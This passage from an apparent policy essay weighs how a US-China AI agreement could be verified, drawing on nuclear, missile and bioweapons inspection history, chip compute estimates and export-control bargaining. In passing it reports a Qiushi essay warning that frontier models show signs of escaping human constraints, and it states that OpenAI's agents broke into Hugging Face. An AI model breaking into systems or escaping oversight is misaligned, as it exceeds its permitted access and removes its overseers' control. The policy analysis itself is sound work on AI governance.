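The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare operators' records with what is on site, and monitor the material between visits with seals and cameras. This works well for material a country has declared. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

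In 1992, inspectors' samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would likewise need a response ready before inspectors found a violation. States would also have less time to respond, because a developer can use a finished model immediately.

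The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, because the factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that broke the treaty, and withdrew in 2019.

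The best precedent for tracking chips is inspection at the gates of missile factories, where inspectors could count the missiles leaving without learning how to make them. But a missile's size and shape reveal a lot about its purpose, while the same AI chip can do permitted or forbidden work. Inspectors would therefore have to check how chips are used inside data centres, where companies keep their most valuable secrets.

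The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a violation can last without inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose companies' secrets.

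A cap on chips would be closest to the missile treaty, and a ban on research closest to the biological convention. Like germ research, AI research can take place in small laboratories, serves both peaceful and military purposes, and leaves few traces outside the building. Inspectors of AI research would therefore depend heavily on insiders like Pasechnik.

### What China has and what its officials write

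Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Chinese developers are therefore much further behind in hardware than the average seven-month gap between models suggests.

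China would have fewer chips to declare than the United States but might be less willing to declare them. The Soviet Union concealed how few long-range missiles it had in the late 1950s because disclosure would have weakened it. An exact count of China's chips could likewise help American officials decide which supplies to cut off.

Chinese official writing now takes seriously the danger of losing control of AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan. The author wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The author added that the danger would cross borders, so no country could manage it alone. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI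 escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers.

This doesn't mean that China wants to slow down. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view, not a change in policy. The Chinese developer Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called for faster regulation but said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

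The proposals for cooperation are cautious too. A follow-up to the November essay suggests that countries first build trust by working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation. Inspecting data centres would be one of the most sensitive subjects, so China might leave it until near the end. That would be a problem if recursive self-improvement began before countries trusted each other enough to allow inspections.

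American willingness is just as uncertain. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a shared test to an inspection. Trump has also opposed global rules that might limit AI.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

Qing Yuan blames repeated export controls by "certain countries", clearly meaning the United States, for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessments. American officials could respond by offering to sell China more chips in return for inspections.

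The United States has both eased and tightened limits on China's access to American AI technology. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In November 2026, according to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026), Washington and American laboratories moved to stop Chinese companies from getting smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, and training their models on American models' answers.

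These controls help preserve the American lead but may make chips harder to count. They give buyers who can't get chips legally a reason to smuggle them, and governments that can't rely on imports a reason to build their own chip factories. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American computing power unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

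Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. For example, it could sell chips only to data centres that admitted inspectors and limited the connections between groups of chips. China would get more capacity to serve customers, while the United States would learn where the chips were. China could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips, but the United States could limit the loss by selling in small batches and delivering each one only if inspectors still had access.

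### Does a large American lead help?

One side of this dispute holds that a large lead makes a deal easier because it gives the United States room to slow down. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues. If the United States is seven months ahead and notices after five, it can restart work before China catches up. With a lead of one month, it would have to react to the first suspicious satellite image. Scher and Thiergart note that if strict chip controls and good security preserved the lead, the United States could regulate its own developers and might not need a treaty in the short term.

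But a treaty could make the follower's disadvantage permanent, so the further behind the follower is, the more reason it has to refuse. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The Soviet Union didn't accept a freeze on long-range missile launchers until it had roughly caught up with the United States.

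A state that is well behind in a race will sometimes sign an agreement to limit it. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but both agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could still test underground, so the Soviet Union could keep trying to catch up. Each side could also detect most violations from outside the other's territory. The two countries failed to ban underground tests partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

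The form of an AI limit may therefore matter more than the size of the lead. If both countries halved their computing power, the United States would keep its advantage of about five to one in supercomputers, based on the United Nations panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues. China could more easily accept an equal cap on each training run. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, Horinger could complete the largest permitted run in about 36 days and Colossus 2 in two and a half days. The United States would give up more under such a cap because it has more unused capacity, but a large lead would make that concession easier to accept.

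An agreement like the one in 1963 could start by capping the size of any single data centre, which both countries can already see from space. A cap at about the size of Colossus 2 would leave China plenty of room to grow and need few inspectors. Developers could get round it by linking several sites, so the cap would slow them only while linking sites remained difficult.
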